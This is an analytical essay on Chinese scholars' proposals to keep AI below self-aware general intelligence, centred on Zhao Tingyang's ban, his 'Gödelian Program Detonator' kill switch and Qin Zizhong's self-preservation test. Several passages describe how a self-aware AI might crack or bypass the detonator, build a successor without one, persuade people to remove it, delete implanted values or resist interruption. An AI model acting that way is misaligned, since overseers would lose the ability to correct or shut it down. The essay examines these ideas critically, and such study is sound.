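# Chinese proposals to keep AI below self-aware general intelligence

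## What these proposals ask for and who makes them

Since about 2017, a small number of Chinese scholars have argued for limits on what kind of artificial intelligence (AI) anyone builds. Some want AI never to acquire self-awareness. Others want research to go more slowly, or want society to decide whether it needs a technology before laboratories start work on it. Most of these scholars are philosophers or historians of science, and a few are AI researchers. They write as individuals, while the Chinese government has promoted AI under a national plan since 2017. They disagree about many things, including how much of the danger comes from AI.

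A cap is a limit on which AI systems may exist. Under a cap, engineers may not build a certain system, or may not build it yet. This differs from a rule on use, such as a hospital's requirement that a doctor check every diagnosis an AI system makes.

The public argument began in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. An online version beat leading Chinese and Korean players in January 2017, and that May AlphaGo defeated China's Ke Jie in the town of Wuzhen. Wen Hui Bao (2017), a Shanghai daily, listed these matches that summer. In April 2017 the physicist Stephen Hawking told a Beijing conference by video that powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst" ever to happen to humanity, according to the transcript, Hawking (2017), *让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园*. In July four academics in Shanghai debated whether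 to stop some technologies before they start. In January 2019 the philosopher Zhao Tingyang argued in Zhao (2019), *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, that the danger of AI lies in self-consciousness rather than capacity. The worry extended to ChatGPT after OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. The following March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The AI researcher Zeng Yi signed the call and explained why to Shen (2023) in an interview for Wen Hui Bao. By 2025 the subject had become superintelligence. That October more than 850 public figures and experts called for a halt to its development, as the Hong Kong bioethicist 劉 (2025) reported in *人類能逃離存在危機嗎？*. In February 2026 Zeng argued for slowing down in an interview, Zeng (2026), *Superintelligence development*.

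### Capability and self-awareness

Narrow AI does one task or a limited range of tasks. AlphaGo is the standard example, and Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, explained in a July 2017 lecture why its victories proved little about intelligence in general. A Go board is regular and finite, the rules are unambiguous, and many past games are recorded in a uniform format. The program learned which moves suit which arrangement of stones from those games and from games against itself. This method may fail when a task lacks any of these features. Wei contrasted AlphaGo with a person taking an egg out of an unfamiliar kind of package, who thinks of a few ways to do it and picks the one least likely to break the egg, without any earlier examples to learn from.

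General AI (often AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people. Neither definition includes an inner life, but Chinese authors often add one. Zeng describes general AI as an information-processing tool at or near the human level, and superintelligence as a life-like entity that would develop a consciousness of its own. Zhao defines "super-AI" as self-aware. The older terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" add to the confusion. Zhu (2017), *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点*, a survey of Chinese opinion for a science magazine, uses "strong AI" for machines that match or surpass human intelligence. The philosopher Wei Yidong (a different Wei, at Shanxi University) uses it in *人工智能发展如何抉择* (2025) both for general AI and for AI that has a mind. A Chinese proposal to restrict strong AI may therefore be about great ability, a mind, or both.

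Yang (2025), in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, disputes the common view that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages on one continuous line. Yang compares the development of AI to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it, and says one way to see the cracks is to compare AI as a tool with AI as an agent. A real break would give legislators a place to set a cap that doesn't look arbitrary, as any point on a continuous line would.

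Self-awareness (自我意识) is a system's ability to take itself, its rules and its aims as objects of thought. Playing Go better does not give a program self-awareness, but a program that could consider whether winning at Go is worthwhile, and then change its own objective, would have a good deal of it. Chinese authors often call this "self-consciousness", and many shift from that meaning to consciousness in the wider sense of having experiences. A system may have one without the other. A dog presumably feels pain without examining its aims, and a machine might conceivably examine its aims without feeling anything.

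A system can be very capable without anyone having shown that it is self-aware, as one of Wei Hui's own examples illustrates. In 2017 Wei told the audience that a computer would certainly break down on an old school problem put in ordinary words: a cage holds chickens and rabbits, with 10 heads and 30 legs between them, so how many are there of each? Wei was right about the programs of the day, but language models now answer this at once (five and five), along with vastly harder problems. Their correct answers are evidence that they can solve such problems, but don't show whether they are self-aware. Even fluent sentences about "my goals" are weak evidence of self-awareness, since the models learned to write from text in which people discuss their own goals.

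Better tests for machine consciousness are hard to find. Wei argues that if a machine did become conscious, people could judge this only by the Turing test, in which a judge talks to an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine, or by some other test, and that philosophy has not yet solved this machine version of the problem of other minds. Wei Hui reached a similar conclusion from science. In the discussion that Wen Hui Bao printed, Wei Hui listed consciousness with the composition of matter, the origin of the universe and the evolution of life as the basic questions that science has left open, and doubted that anyone could yet explain how a physical system produces consciousness. Failing to prove that a system is self-aware doesn't show that it isn't, and anyone who proposes to forbid self-aware AI has to say how an inspector would recognise it.

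### Four requests that are easy to confuse

Between them, these scholars make four requests, which would have quite different effects. Hardly any of them call for stopping AI.

Some proposals would ban only one kind of AI. At the Shanghai debate of 8 July 2017, which Wen Hui Bao's *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* (2017) reports at length, Wei Hui proposed as a bottom line that AI research must not touch human consciousness. Wei modelled this on the law on cloning. Researchers imitating the brain could move from calculation to reasoning and then to memory, but would have to stop at consciousness. Wei proposed no limit on how powerful a system could become below that line. Zhao's ban on machines that can reflect on their own rules is another example.

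Refusing a technology at its source means deciding against it before research is under way. Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science who took part in the same discussion, told the scientists that science and technology bring dangers, so people have to stop some technologies at the source. Jiang compared the usual attitude to raising a tiger because it is still small and far from eating anyone. On this view, it is better to decide first whether to keep a tiger. But that decision has to be made when nobody knows much about what the research will yield, whereas Wei Hui's line applies to a property that people can at least name. Jiang classes AI among the technologies that are highly controversial but that a country now has no choice but to pursue, and so is not demanding that China give it up.

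Another request is to slow down or pause. Liu Yidong, a historian of science who studies technological catastrophe, argues in Liu (2020), *科技重大风险与人类安全危机*, that development of high-risk frontier technology should slow or stop for a time when the technology is in serious dispute. Liu reasons that humanity has a long future ahead, so a few decades either way make no great difference to it. Slowing down loses the world some time if the pessimists are wrong, but pressing on may lose it the last chance to correct the error if the optimists are wrong. The argument is weakest in treating the harm from delay as small, because a few decades matter a great deal to a patient waiting for a treatment, and Liu concedes that individuals and companies cannot wait that long. Liu discusses AI alongside gene editing and synthetic biology, and goes further elsewhere in the same paper, but this request would let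 work resume once the means of control have caught up.

The mildest proposal is to keep AI as a tool. Wei holds that human purposes require only AI that imitates a mind's outward functions, or specialised systems joined into a so-called general one, and that there is no need to build a really conscious machine. This is mainly advice about what engineers should aim for, and it allows for very capable machines. It approaches a ban only where Wei adds that people should strictly limit conscious AI if necessary.

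"AI is a tool" can also be a plain description. Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Zhu quotes, called AI a new kind of tool in July 2017 while reassuring readers that workers would change roles rather than lose them. He was describing AI as it stood and asked for no limit on it. A commentary in Asia Times on the superintelligence statement of October 2025 contrasts Western anxiety with a Chinese discourse in which AI is first and foremost a tool for technological advancement. That may hold for much of Chinese opinion, but it fits these scholars badly, because several of them fear that AI will stop being a tool.

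Actual documents combine these requests. The October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably. This is a ban on one kind of AI, but the condition for lifting it makes it close to a pause. The letter that Zeng signed in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, though Zeng told Shen that six months was only a suggestion and too short to think through the risks and guard against them.

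### The speakers and their institutions

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is the best known abroad of the people making these proposals. This is partly because the translator Jeffrey Ding devoted a full issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI writing to Zhao's long essay on superintelligence. The issue's title, *The Bostrom of China?*, likens Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who made superintelligence a topic in the West. Zhao also contributed to a volume on AI and Chinese philosophy from the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, as did the ethicist He Huaihong and others.

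The Chinese Academy of Sciences, by contrast, is the country's main body for natural science. It employs Zeng Yi at its Institute of Automation and Liu Yidong at its Institute for the History of Natural Sciences. Jiang Xiaoyuan headed the school of the history and culture of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University at the time of the 2017 debate. The remaining philosophers work at various universities. Wei Yidong is at Shanxi University and Yang Qingfeng is at Fudan University. Fudan held a forum on "ultraintelligent machines" in April 2025, which it described in *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025). *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026), a report from June 2026, lists people from the Academy of Social Sciences, other universities and China's electronics standards institute, so by then the subject had spread beyond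 philosophy departments.

Historians and philosophers of science are so prominent partly because of how their field developed in China. It grew up under the name "dialectics of nature", after an unfinished manuscript by Friedrich Engels, and combined subjects that elsewhere usually belong to separate departments. The *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, which published Zhao's 2019 paper, covers the philosophy, history, sociology and cultural study of science and technology. Because people in this field study science itself, they don't put their own laboratories at risk by asking whether a line of research should continue. Wang and Zhang, two philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, ask this question in the same journal. Their paper, *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development*, starts from the premise that people should not do everything science makes possible. It proposes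 a mild remedy of assessing decisions in advance and reviewing them in stages.

Liu's 2020 paper also uses Marxist language to blame the Western market economy since the Industrial Revolution for sacrificing the environment and human safety to competition. An author who blames the Western model can criticize technology harshly without attacking Chinese policy, which probably makes the position easier to hold, though Liu does not offer this as a reason. Marxist arguments can also count against a cap. Yuan, in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, argues from historical materialism that the benefits and risks of AI both come from its application, which depends on a society's mode of production. On that view, the society needs to change, and there is little point in forbidding a kind of machine.

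Liu Yidong objects to the slogan that science has no forbidden zones. Its defenders often grant that technology may have them, but not science. Liu replies that discoveries lead to applications, so anyone who accepts limits on technology must also accept limits on science. To make this position less hostile to science, Liu Yidong draws on the philosopher Liu Dachun, who proposed examining science in a plural and tolerant spirit (审度) as an alternative to defending or attacking it. *Bottom-line Thinking and Reconsideration of Science and Technology* (Liu 2024), written after the surge in AI, relies on that idea again and treats the weak response to the surge as further evidence against the Western model.

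The field's critics have a place to publish but little standing. Liu complains that the history, sociology and philosophy of science are each at the edge of their parent discipline, although science and technology have been central to economic life for more than a century.

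## Zhao Tingyang's ban on AI that can reflect on itself

Zhao Tingyang wants the world to ban any AI that combines very broad abilities with the power to examine and change its own rules. He would let any other AI become as powerful as engineers can make it. He made this case in the long essay that Ding presented to English readers in 2018, the 2019 article on self-consciousness, a 2021 chapter for the Berggruen Institute's volume, and a short book in 2022. The chapter contains most of the steps in his argument. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of the book, Zhou explains that Zhao's self-aware "super-AI" would also outperform general AI.

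### Power without self-awareness

Zhao thinks people fear AI for the wrong reason, namely that machines keep overtaking them. Every useful machine does something better than people can, which is why they build it. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program, can beat any human player but threatens nobody. Self-driving cars and AI doctors are tools, and even a robot that could do many kinds of work would only be a new source of labour. In Zhao's view, people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however powerful.

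Zhao thinks self-awareness is different because of what it lets human beings do. People can reflect on their own actions, values and thoughts, so they can conceive of any evil deed and choose to do it. In his view, that makes them the most dangerous intelligent creatures on earth, and only a machine with the same freedom and more power could be worse. He compares making such a machine with the story of creation, in which God gave people free will and so gave up control over what they thought and did. God could do this safely because he was infinitely stronger than they were, but the makers of a self-aware AI would be giving the same freedom to something stronger than themselves.

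Self-awareness plausibly adds a danger, since a machine that can reject the aim it was built for may do things nobody planned for. The claim that there is no serious danger without it is much less plausible. People can also lose control of a program that follows its rules exactly, when it runs in conditions its author did not foresee. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a small program that copied itself between computers. It had no self-awareness, but it spread far more aggressively than he intended and clogged thousands of machines before anyone could stop it. Zhao's cap would not cover a far more capable system that also lacked self-awareness. With a badly chosen aim, such a system could do far more damage, and it might resist interruption simply because interruption would keep it from finishing its task.

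Zhao himself describes disasters that could happen without a self-aware machine. Ding's summary of the 2018 essay lists AI weapons, unemployment and people growing apart among the nearer risks. By 2021 Zhao was fairly relaxed about unemployment, because earlier technical revolutions had created new jobs. He worried more that people who neither work nor need each other would lose any sense of what life is for. He also imagined a privileged class keeping longer life and higher intelligence for itself, until the hopeless majority preferred mutual destruction. He wrote that humanity might perish in that struggle before any super-AI came to rule it. So when Zhao calls AI without self-awareness harmless, he can only mean that it would not turn against people on its own.

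### Technical and existential upgrades

Zhao distinguishes between a technological upgrade, which makes something better at what it already does, and an existential upgrade, which turns one kind of being into a more advanced kind. Many viruses, fish and reptiles have evolved to near perfection without becoming anything else. Similarly, Zhao argues, a Turing machine (the mathematical model of a computer, which follows fixed rules one step at a time) is unlikely to become a "super-Turing machine" that reflects on its rules just by getting faster. Scientists would have to add that ability. If he is right, a law could ban self-awareness by forbidding that specific act, without eventually banning all improvement in AI.

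The term "existential upgrade" is too vague for the law. Yang quotes Zhao using it for any technology or institution that opens up a new way of life, which would probably include writing and the internet, but the ban needs the narrower meaning. Yang also thinks "upgrade" suggests too smooth a change for superintelligence and prefers to call it a leap.

Zhao supports the distinction with examples of what a Turing machine can't do. It can work out the ten-thousandth decimal of pi, but if asked for the last decimal it will calculate forever, while a person sees that the question has no answer and drops it. Paradoxes such as "this sentence is a lie" would trap it in the same way. People can set such problems aside, and when their rules fail they can revise them or invent new ones. Zhao thinks a machine cannot, because no algorithm can change its own preset rules.

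The pi example fits a program written to compute digits. Today's language models reply that pi has no last decimal, which is no more a sign of self-awareness than their answer about the chickens and rabbits. As for the claim about algorithms, programmers have written programs that alter their own code since the early days of computing. Zhao could answer that such a program still obeys some higher rule that stays fixed. But in a learning system that rule may amount to "keep whatever changes improve the score", and nobody can predict from it what the system will later do. Zhao gives little reason to rule out self-awareness arising in training without anyone intending it, in which case there would be no single act to forbid.

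In the 2019 article, Zhao argues that AI would become a challenge to mankind if it could reflect on its own system and remake it with new rules, and especially if it invented a language of its own as versatile as human language. Natural language can describe itself, which is why people can write dictionaries and grammars. Zhou explains that a machine with an equivalent language could use it to reinterpret and redefine all its programs. An inspector could at least look for such a language. But Zhao also suggests that Alan Turing may already have seen language ability as equivalent to the capacity for self-awareness. On that view, a machine that merely talks as well as a person would have that capacity and fall under the ban. When Zhao wrote this, he believed that no machine had yet passed Turing's test.

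### Human values as a danger

Zhao expects that teaching a powerful AI to respect and love people would make it more dangerous, contrary to a common hope. He traces human conflict to desires, emotions and incompatible values. In his view, a machine that adopted one set of values would oppose or despise people who hold another, and it would make their quarrels worse. He also thinks a super-AI would have no reason to keep a moral code that served people at its own expense, and would most likely delete it as if it were a virus.

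If super-AI does come, Zhao hopes it will have no desires or values. A mind without preferences would have no motive for cruelty and no use for power. He compares such a mind to the Buddha nature and to the "I" in the ancient philosopher Zhuangzi's saying "I have lost myself", reading "myself" as the preferences that are lost and "I" as the pure mind that remains. In the novel *Journey to the West*, the gods still consider the Monkey King dangerous after they imprison him under a mountain, and he stops being a threat only when he attains Buddhahood. Zhao concludes that people would be reckless to create a Monkey King of their own.

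Zhao's prediction that a self-aware machine would delete its moral code doesn't fit well with the idea of a harmless, Buddha-like super-AI. A machine without preferences would have no reason to delete the code, so the prediction assumes that a self-aware machine wants freedom and has interests to defend. If self-awareness always brings such wants, a Buddha-like super-AI is impossible. If it doesn't, the danger comes from combining self-awareness with those wants, and a law could target the wants instead. Zhao never argues that self-awareness must bring them.

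Other Chinese philosophers doubt that a conscious machine would have to be an enemy. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma draw on evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that people and AI could live in harmony as different kinds of intelligent being.

### Continued life as a limit on invention

Zhao would object even to a harmonious arrangement if the AI were much stronger than people, because a super-AI that protected people kindly would still rule them, and they would live on without authority over their own existence. He asks why anyone should want to create such a ruler.

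Zhao's positive principle is *shengsheng* (生生), a phrase from the *Book of Changes* that means roughly flourishing and continued life. He divides reason into two sides, one concerned with truth and technical feasibility and the other with survival. Both are indispensable, but survival sets the limit, so nobody may do anything that threatens the continued existence of the species. Zhao connects this with *zuo* (作), the old word for making. He takes its earliest written form to show a foot pressing down a plough, though the more common view is that it shows the making of a shirt collar. The inventions that ancient texts praise, such as fishing nets, boats, calendars and writing, all helped people to secure a future. Zhao argues that technology more or less kept to that purpose until 1945. Since then people have been able to make things that could end their own history, and he calls it a gamble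 to invent something that they can't control. He concludes that nobody should develop technology capable of destroying the species or civilisation.

The rule has an advantage over ordinary weighing of harms and benefits, because a benefit is worth nothing to an extinct species. But "capable of destroying" is very broad. Genetic research that leads to vaccines might also help someone design a plague, yet giving it up could endanger the species too, if a natural plague came first. A usable rule needs a threshold for how likely the disaster must be. Zhao gives none, and he admits that people can't even predict which risks would prove intolerable. He avoids this problem for super-AI by treating the loss of control as practically certain, so his argument again depends on his claims about self-awareness.

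### The four safety conditions

Zhao lists four minimum conditions for people and super-AI to coexist. Together they form an argument by elimination, in which he tries to make coexistence safe, finds that he can't, and rules it out.

The first item on the list is an almost unlimited supply of energy for both people and AI, from very efficient solar power or stable nuclear fusion, so that they do not compete for the means of survival. This would remove one motive for conflict, but it would not settle who decides what happens. Zhao himself points out that power and status are worth having only because most people lack them.

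Next, people must keep technical control. Zhao would build in a self-destruct program that goes off whenever the AI tries to modify or delete its programming, including the self-destruct program itself. He calls this the "Gödelian Program Detonator".

The third item on the list is a warning that the detonator may not be enough. An AI able to reflect on itself might have an unforeseen ability to crack human programming. Or its mind might go wrong, as human minds do, so that it stubbornly sought to destroy itself when people depended on it for survival. The detonator would then work as designed, but it would send civilisation back to pre-modern conditions or worse. People who depended on the AI could hardly threaten to use the detonator, since they would be threatening themselves.

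Zhao therefore concludes that the only sure method is to forbid the development of all-capable AI that can reflect on itself, and that any AI under human control has to be deficient in some way. Taken literally, this ban would allow a machine with full self-awareness but modest abilities, because it is not all-capable. Yet Zhao holds that self-awareness is what makes AI dangerous and that technical upgrades can easily increase its abilities, so he ought to want that machine forbidden too.

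The detonator also appears in Ding's summary of the 2018 essay, and according to Zhou it remains in the 2022 book. If everyone kept to the ban, there would be no super-AI to destroy, so the detonator makes sense only as a fallback in case someone breaks the ban. Zhao has already explained why nobody should rely on this fallback.

### Does Gödel's theorem support the detonator?

Zhao calls the detonator a philosophical fancy and leaves it to scientists to find out whether anyone could build it. But he argues that it might hold up against an AI that can reflect on itself, because the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every system has loopholes it can't resolve.

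Gödel's theorem of 1931 is narrower than that. In its modern form it concerns any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list. For each such system there is an arithmetical statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel found one by giving every formula a number, so that statements about formulas become statements about numbers. This makes it possible to construct a sentence G for which the system proves

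G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝)

Here ⌜G⌝ is the number of G, and Prov(n) means that the system can prove the formula with number n. In effect, G means that the system cannot prove G. If the system could prove G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and from that derive the negation of G, so it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and G is true.

The detonator is supposed to be a similar blind spot inside the AI. But the detonator is software, and deleting software doesn't require proving a theorem, so the system's inability to prove G wouldn't protect it. An AI could also leave the detonator alone and build a successor without one, or persuade someone to remove it. The blind spot isn't permanent either. Anyone who reasons about the system from outside, and trusts it to be consistent, can see that G is true and add it as a new axiom. The enlarged system has its own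 undecidable sentence, but it is a different one. Stepping outside a system in this way is what Zhao means by reflection, so the theorem gives the least protection against the kind of machine he has in mind.

Another result, which Henry Rice proved in the 1950s, comes closer to what he needs. No general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no AI could have a method for seeing through every possible trap, but it would have to see through only one. For the same reason, the engineers would have no general method for checking that a trap catches every kind of tampering.

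Zhao also uses Gödel to argue that machines can't become self-aware by themselves. He writes that a mathematical system never produces a statement about itself unless someone like Gödel forces it to. Taken literally, this is false, because a program that lists the theorems of arithmetic will eventually print a coded version of "if this system is consistent, then G", where G is Gödel's self-referring sentence, without any prompting. Zhao could fairly reply that the program doesn't understand what it has printed, and that it took a mathematician to see that a fact about numbers was also a fact about proofs. But his argument would then depend on a claim about understanding, which Gödel's theorem doesn't support because it isn't about understanding.

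Yang also expects the "Gödel bomb" to fail. He would rather have a superintelligence that shuts itself down when people ask, because it holds humanity as its highest purpose, much as a person may sacrifice their life for a cause. Such a machine would not want to tamper with anything. But its purpose would be an implanted value, and Zhao expects a self-aware machine to delete those.

### Tianxia as the enforcer

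Zhao doesn't think that moral argument will make anyone obey the ban. Once capital, technology and political power combine, he writes, ethical criticism can't stop a risky technology. He sees a deeper cause in the modern belief that people may decide what they become. That project began with education and ends, in his view, with gene editing and AI, as people try to make beings better than themselves. And because modern societies take the individual as the unit of value, individually rational choices may be ruinous for everyone. Voting doesn't help, he thinks, because it only adds up what individuals want.

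The ban therefore needs a world constitution and a political system able to enforce it. Zhao's model is tianxia, "all under heaven", an idea he traces to the Zhou dynasty some 3,000 years ago and has reworked for the future. It rests on three principles. First, the whole world becomes one political unit, with no country outside it. Second, reducing mutual harm comes before increasing one's own gain, a principle Zhao calls relational rationality. Third, under "Confucian improvement", a change counts as an improvement only if everyone gains. This is stricter than the economists' Pareto improvement, in which somebody gains and nobody loses.

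*Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, records a discussion at the Free University of Berlin in November 2019 in which Zhao described the institutions. States would continue to run their domestic affairs, and a new layer above them would deal with global problems, including nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. The United Nations doesn't qualify, because it has no power over states. Decisions would follow a scheme adapted from the ancient statesman Jizi, who gave three votes to human opinion (the ruler, the ministers and the people) and two to divination. If both divinations were unfavourable, a proposal failed even if the ruler, ministers and people all supported it. Zhao replaces the diviners with a committee of scientists and a committee of scholars in the humanities, and leaves one vote for the public. The public would say what it wanted, and the committees would then approve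 or veto it. They could presumably stop a super-AI that most of the world wanted. Zhao calls this scheme "smart democracy", and still paired it with tianxia in a 2024 interview for Global Dialogue, *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*.

Among the philosophers in Berlin, Luise Müller asked Zhao how this kind of cooperation would arise and remain stable, and whether it needed a central power to punish those who refused. Zhao replied that stable rules come from either long custom or strong authority, that altruism is too rare to rely on, and that he had no practical strategy to offer. Stefan Gosepath objected that a member strong enough to dominate the others for a long time might find it rational to keep doing so. A country far ahead in AI could be in that position. Ralph Weber suspected that the theory puts China at the core of the new order. Christian Neuhäuser asked who would own such a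 world, and Zhao answered that it must belong to everyone and that its inventor could just as well have come from Liechtenstein.

Neuhäuser also asked where companies would fit in, and Zhao admitted that he had not studied them. This is a serious omission for a ban on AI, since companies build most of the leading systems. Zhao named AI, along with controlled nuclear fusion and quantum technology, as one of the technologies that a tianxia system would require. He must mean AI without self-awareness. Even so, the authority that is supposed to limit AI could exist only after AI had advanced a long way.

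### The ban before there is a world order

Until such an order exists, the ban seems to be of little use. If one country gave up super-AI on its own, another could still build it, and Zhao's account of individual rationality suggests that each country will reason this way.

But his own premises point to a different conclusion. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of such a trap, each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other side does. The super-AI Zhao describes would rule its makers along with everyone else, so a government that believed him would gain nothing by winning the race. If a rival built such a machine first, building another would not help. The only governments with a reason to race are therefore those that doubt the danger or think they could keep control. Dealing with them requires evidence that the danger is real and a way to check what others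 are building. Both are difficult, but states can work on them without a world constitution, as they already have with treaties and inspections for nuclear material.

Walter Pfannkuche made a more general point in Berlin that supports this. He argued that self-interested parties can learn to restrain themselves because nobody will cooperate with a partner they can't trust, so it is unclear what relational rationality adds. Zhao replied that it rules out the worst outcomes, such as mutual ruin, and allows gains that self-interest would miss. A treaty would be weaker than a world constitution, since a country can refuse to sign it or withdraw. But it could start much sooner, and a single laboratory could start sooner still by declining to build machines that set their own aims. Either approach would require knowing what counts as self-awareness.

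### Qin's test for self-awareness

In *人工智能的心智及其限度* (The mind of AI and its limits), Qin Zizhong (2022), a philosopher at Hainan University, objects that Zhao defines human self-awareness without showing how an AI could acquire it or how anyone could test for it. Jiang Yi (2019) had already complained that people argue about AI and self-consciousness without first distinguishing consciousness from intelligence. Qin accepts Zhao's definition, in which a self-aware mind can express anything in thought and can also think about its own thinking. Qin thinks computer languages can already express enough, so the remaining requirement is the ability to reflect.

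Qin expects reflection to grow out of learning. If programmers fix all of a machine's goals, it pursues them without noticing itself and may wreck itself in the process. Qin then considers a machine that can revise some of its goals while others stay fixed. It can reach its target by a route that carries a 50 per cent chance of losing an arm, or by one that leaves it undamaged. If it learns by itself to take the safe route, Qin argues, it already functions much like a person weighing a risk. Qin calls this unsupervised learning, but that term usually means finding patterns in unlabelled data, and Qin's example is closer to learning by trial and error.

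Qin doesn't trust the Turing test, because it rewards programs for deceiving the judge and doesn't show whether they are self-aware. Qin's alternative assumes that a mind ranks what it values. If xRy means "x is at least as good as y", the ranking must be connected (xRy or yRx holds for any two options) and transitive (xRy and yRz together imply xRz). A self-aware machine should have one such ranking for its task, another for its own parts, and a third that relates the two. Qin imagines a robot forest ranger called Azhi. Its task ranking places teammates above wild animals and animals above trees, while its ranking of its own parts places its program above its body and its body above an arm.

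Azhi then has to choose what to do in two steps, and Qin scores each choice by how much it adds to the task and how much it harms the robot.

| Choice | Gain for the task | Harm to Azhi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step one, action 1 | 10 | −10 (program damaged) | 0 |
| Step one, action 2 | 6 | −1 (less efficient) | 5 |
| Step one, action 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Step one, action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step two after action 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
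| Step two after action 3 | 8 | −3 (hardware damaged) | 5 |
| Step two after action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A machine that always picks action 1 acts only for the task, and Qin judges that it is not self-aware. The routes that begin with actions 2 and 3 both total 10 over the two steps, but the route through action 2 does less for the task (11 against 13) and less harm to Azhi (1 against 3). If Azhi learns to prefer that route without anyone programming the preference, Qin concludes that it is aware of its own value, at least functionally. In a full test, independent judges would compare the machine's work with that of ordinary people, and the machine would pass if they could hardly ever tell the two apart. Qin presents the two-step version only as an illustration and accepts that a real test might need many more steps.

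Qin, unlike Zhao, has proposed a test that engineers could try. But it detects self-preservation, not the reflection that Zhao wants to forbid. A robot vacuum cleaner that stops work to recharge also balances its task against its own condition, and nobody thinks it reflects on its rules. It makes little difference if the machine learns this habit instead of being programmed with it, because any machine that does worse when damaged will tend to learn to avoid damage. The test can also miss self-awareness in someone who puts a task before personal safety, such as a firefighter who runs into a collapsing building. To test for Zhao's kind of reflection, an examiner would have to check whether Azhi can question the scores themselves, for instance by asking why trees should matter less than animals.

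Qin's treatment of action 4 is a further problem for anyone who wants to use the test to enforce a ban. A machine that takes action 4 protects itself completely and does nothing for its task. Qin excludes this action because such a machine would defeat the purpose of building AI, and grants that the exclusion has nothing to do with whether the machine is self-aware. But Zhao worries most about machines that put themselves before their work.

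Instead of a ban, Qin wants researchers to study how machine consciousness might arise and work out principles for moderate intervention, without rejecting machine consciousness outright or exaggerating it. Qin's confidence again rests partly on Gödel. Since no sufficiently powerful formal system can prove every truth, Qin argues, AI as a formal system will fall short of human beings in overall ability, even if it beats them in single fields. The theorem doesn't support this any better than it supports the detonator. It would show that people are ahead only if they could always recognise the truths that a machine misses. They would have to know that the machine's system is consistent, which they may have no way of knowing if the system is complicated.

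## Jiang Xiaoyuan and the 2017 Shanghai debate on stopping AI at its source

Jiang Xiaoyuan wants people to decide about a dangerous technology before it exists, so following his advice would not require a test for self-awareness. He argued for this on 8 July 2017 before some 300 people at one of Wen Hui Bao's public lectures in Shanghai. The computer scientist Wei Hui gave the lecture, then discussed it with Jiang, the brain researcher Lin Longnian of East China Normal University and the Fudan sociologist Yu Hai, who chaired the discussion. Wen Hui Bao presented the event as a clash between two humanities scholars, Jiang and Yu, and two natural scientists, Wei and Lin. The discussion roughly followed that division, although Wei made the most specific proposal for a limit.

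### Jobs and social order

Jiang began with factory robots. He said that China led the world in using them and that large numbers of workers might lose their jobs before society was ready. He suggested that local governments could consider supporting robots that upgrade how a factory makes its products, but should not encourage robots that merely cut costs. This is much milder than stopping a technology, since a company could still buy cost-cutting robots with its own money.

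A case from the audience shows why the rule would be hard to apply. The second instalment in Wen Hui Bao (2017) quotes a personnel manager whose company made solar panels in Hangzhou. Robot arms had cut one workshop from more than 300 people to 80 and raised its efficiency. The remaining workers had to learn programming and read data from the equipment, but the manager found them less careful than workers of 20 or 30 years earlier, and they often missed faults. The robots had both upgraded production and cut costs, so a local official could have classed them either way.

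Wei told the manager that machines easily replace simple, repetitive work, and that factories in Zhejiang were short of labour anyway when migrant workers went home for the Spring Festival. He thought job losses might be growing pains that Chinese industry had to bear. Jiang asked whether existing institutions and morals could support a society in which most people did not work. They might use their leisure to create things, he said, but they would also have unlimited time to build up grievances.

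Jiang had a good reply to the usual claim that new technology creates new jobs. He pointed out that the same experts predict AI will be able to do more than 90 per cent of jobs, and asked whether the new jobs are among them. A new job helps a displaced worker only if a machine can't soon do it too. But Jiang also claimed that mass unemployment must make society irreversibly unstable, and that AI might even destroy humanity in the end. He didn't explain how the first would lead to the second, and either could happen without the other. The claim about instability is also too strong, since retired people don't work and seldom riot, presumably because they have pensions. A government that feared unrest could therefore provide incomes without restricting AI.

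The question has become more urgent since then. In his lecture, Wei mentioned a forecast, which he credited to Hawking, that machines would take over half of all occupations within 20 years. He said it badly underestimated how complex those jobs are. In June 2026 Huang Tiejun, chair of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told reporters that robots might reach human level in everyday work within two or three years. According to 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), he added that they would first need a better grasp of physical common sense and better control of their energy use.

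### Raising the tiger

Wei had noted on one of his slides that nobody can settle who is guilty when a driverless car causes an accident. Jiang asked what he would do about such harms now that he had seen them. Wei said that researchers still understood them poorly and would keep developing the technology. Jiang asked whether he saw a problem with that, and Wei agreed there was one.

Wei illustrated this with traffic lights. A car's camera can mistake other red and green objects for a signal, so engineers thought of giving every crossing an internet address. A car could then find its position by GPS and look up the state of the lights online. Someone could hack the site and change the signals, but Wei said the designer would try the method anyway because he had never tried it before. While a risk is small or still under control, researchers think more about whether something is challenging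 or feasible.

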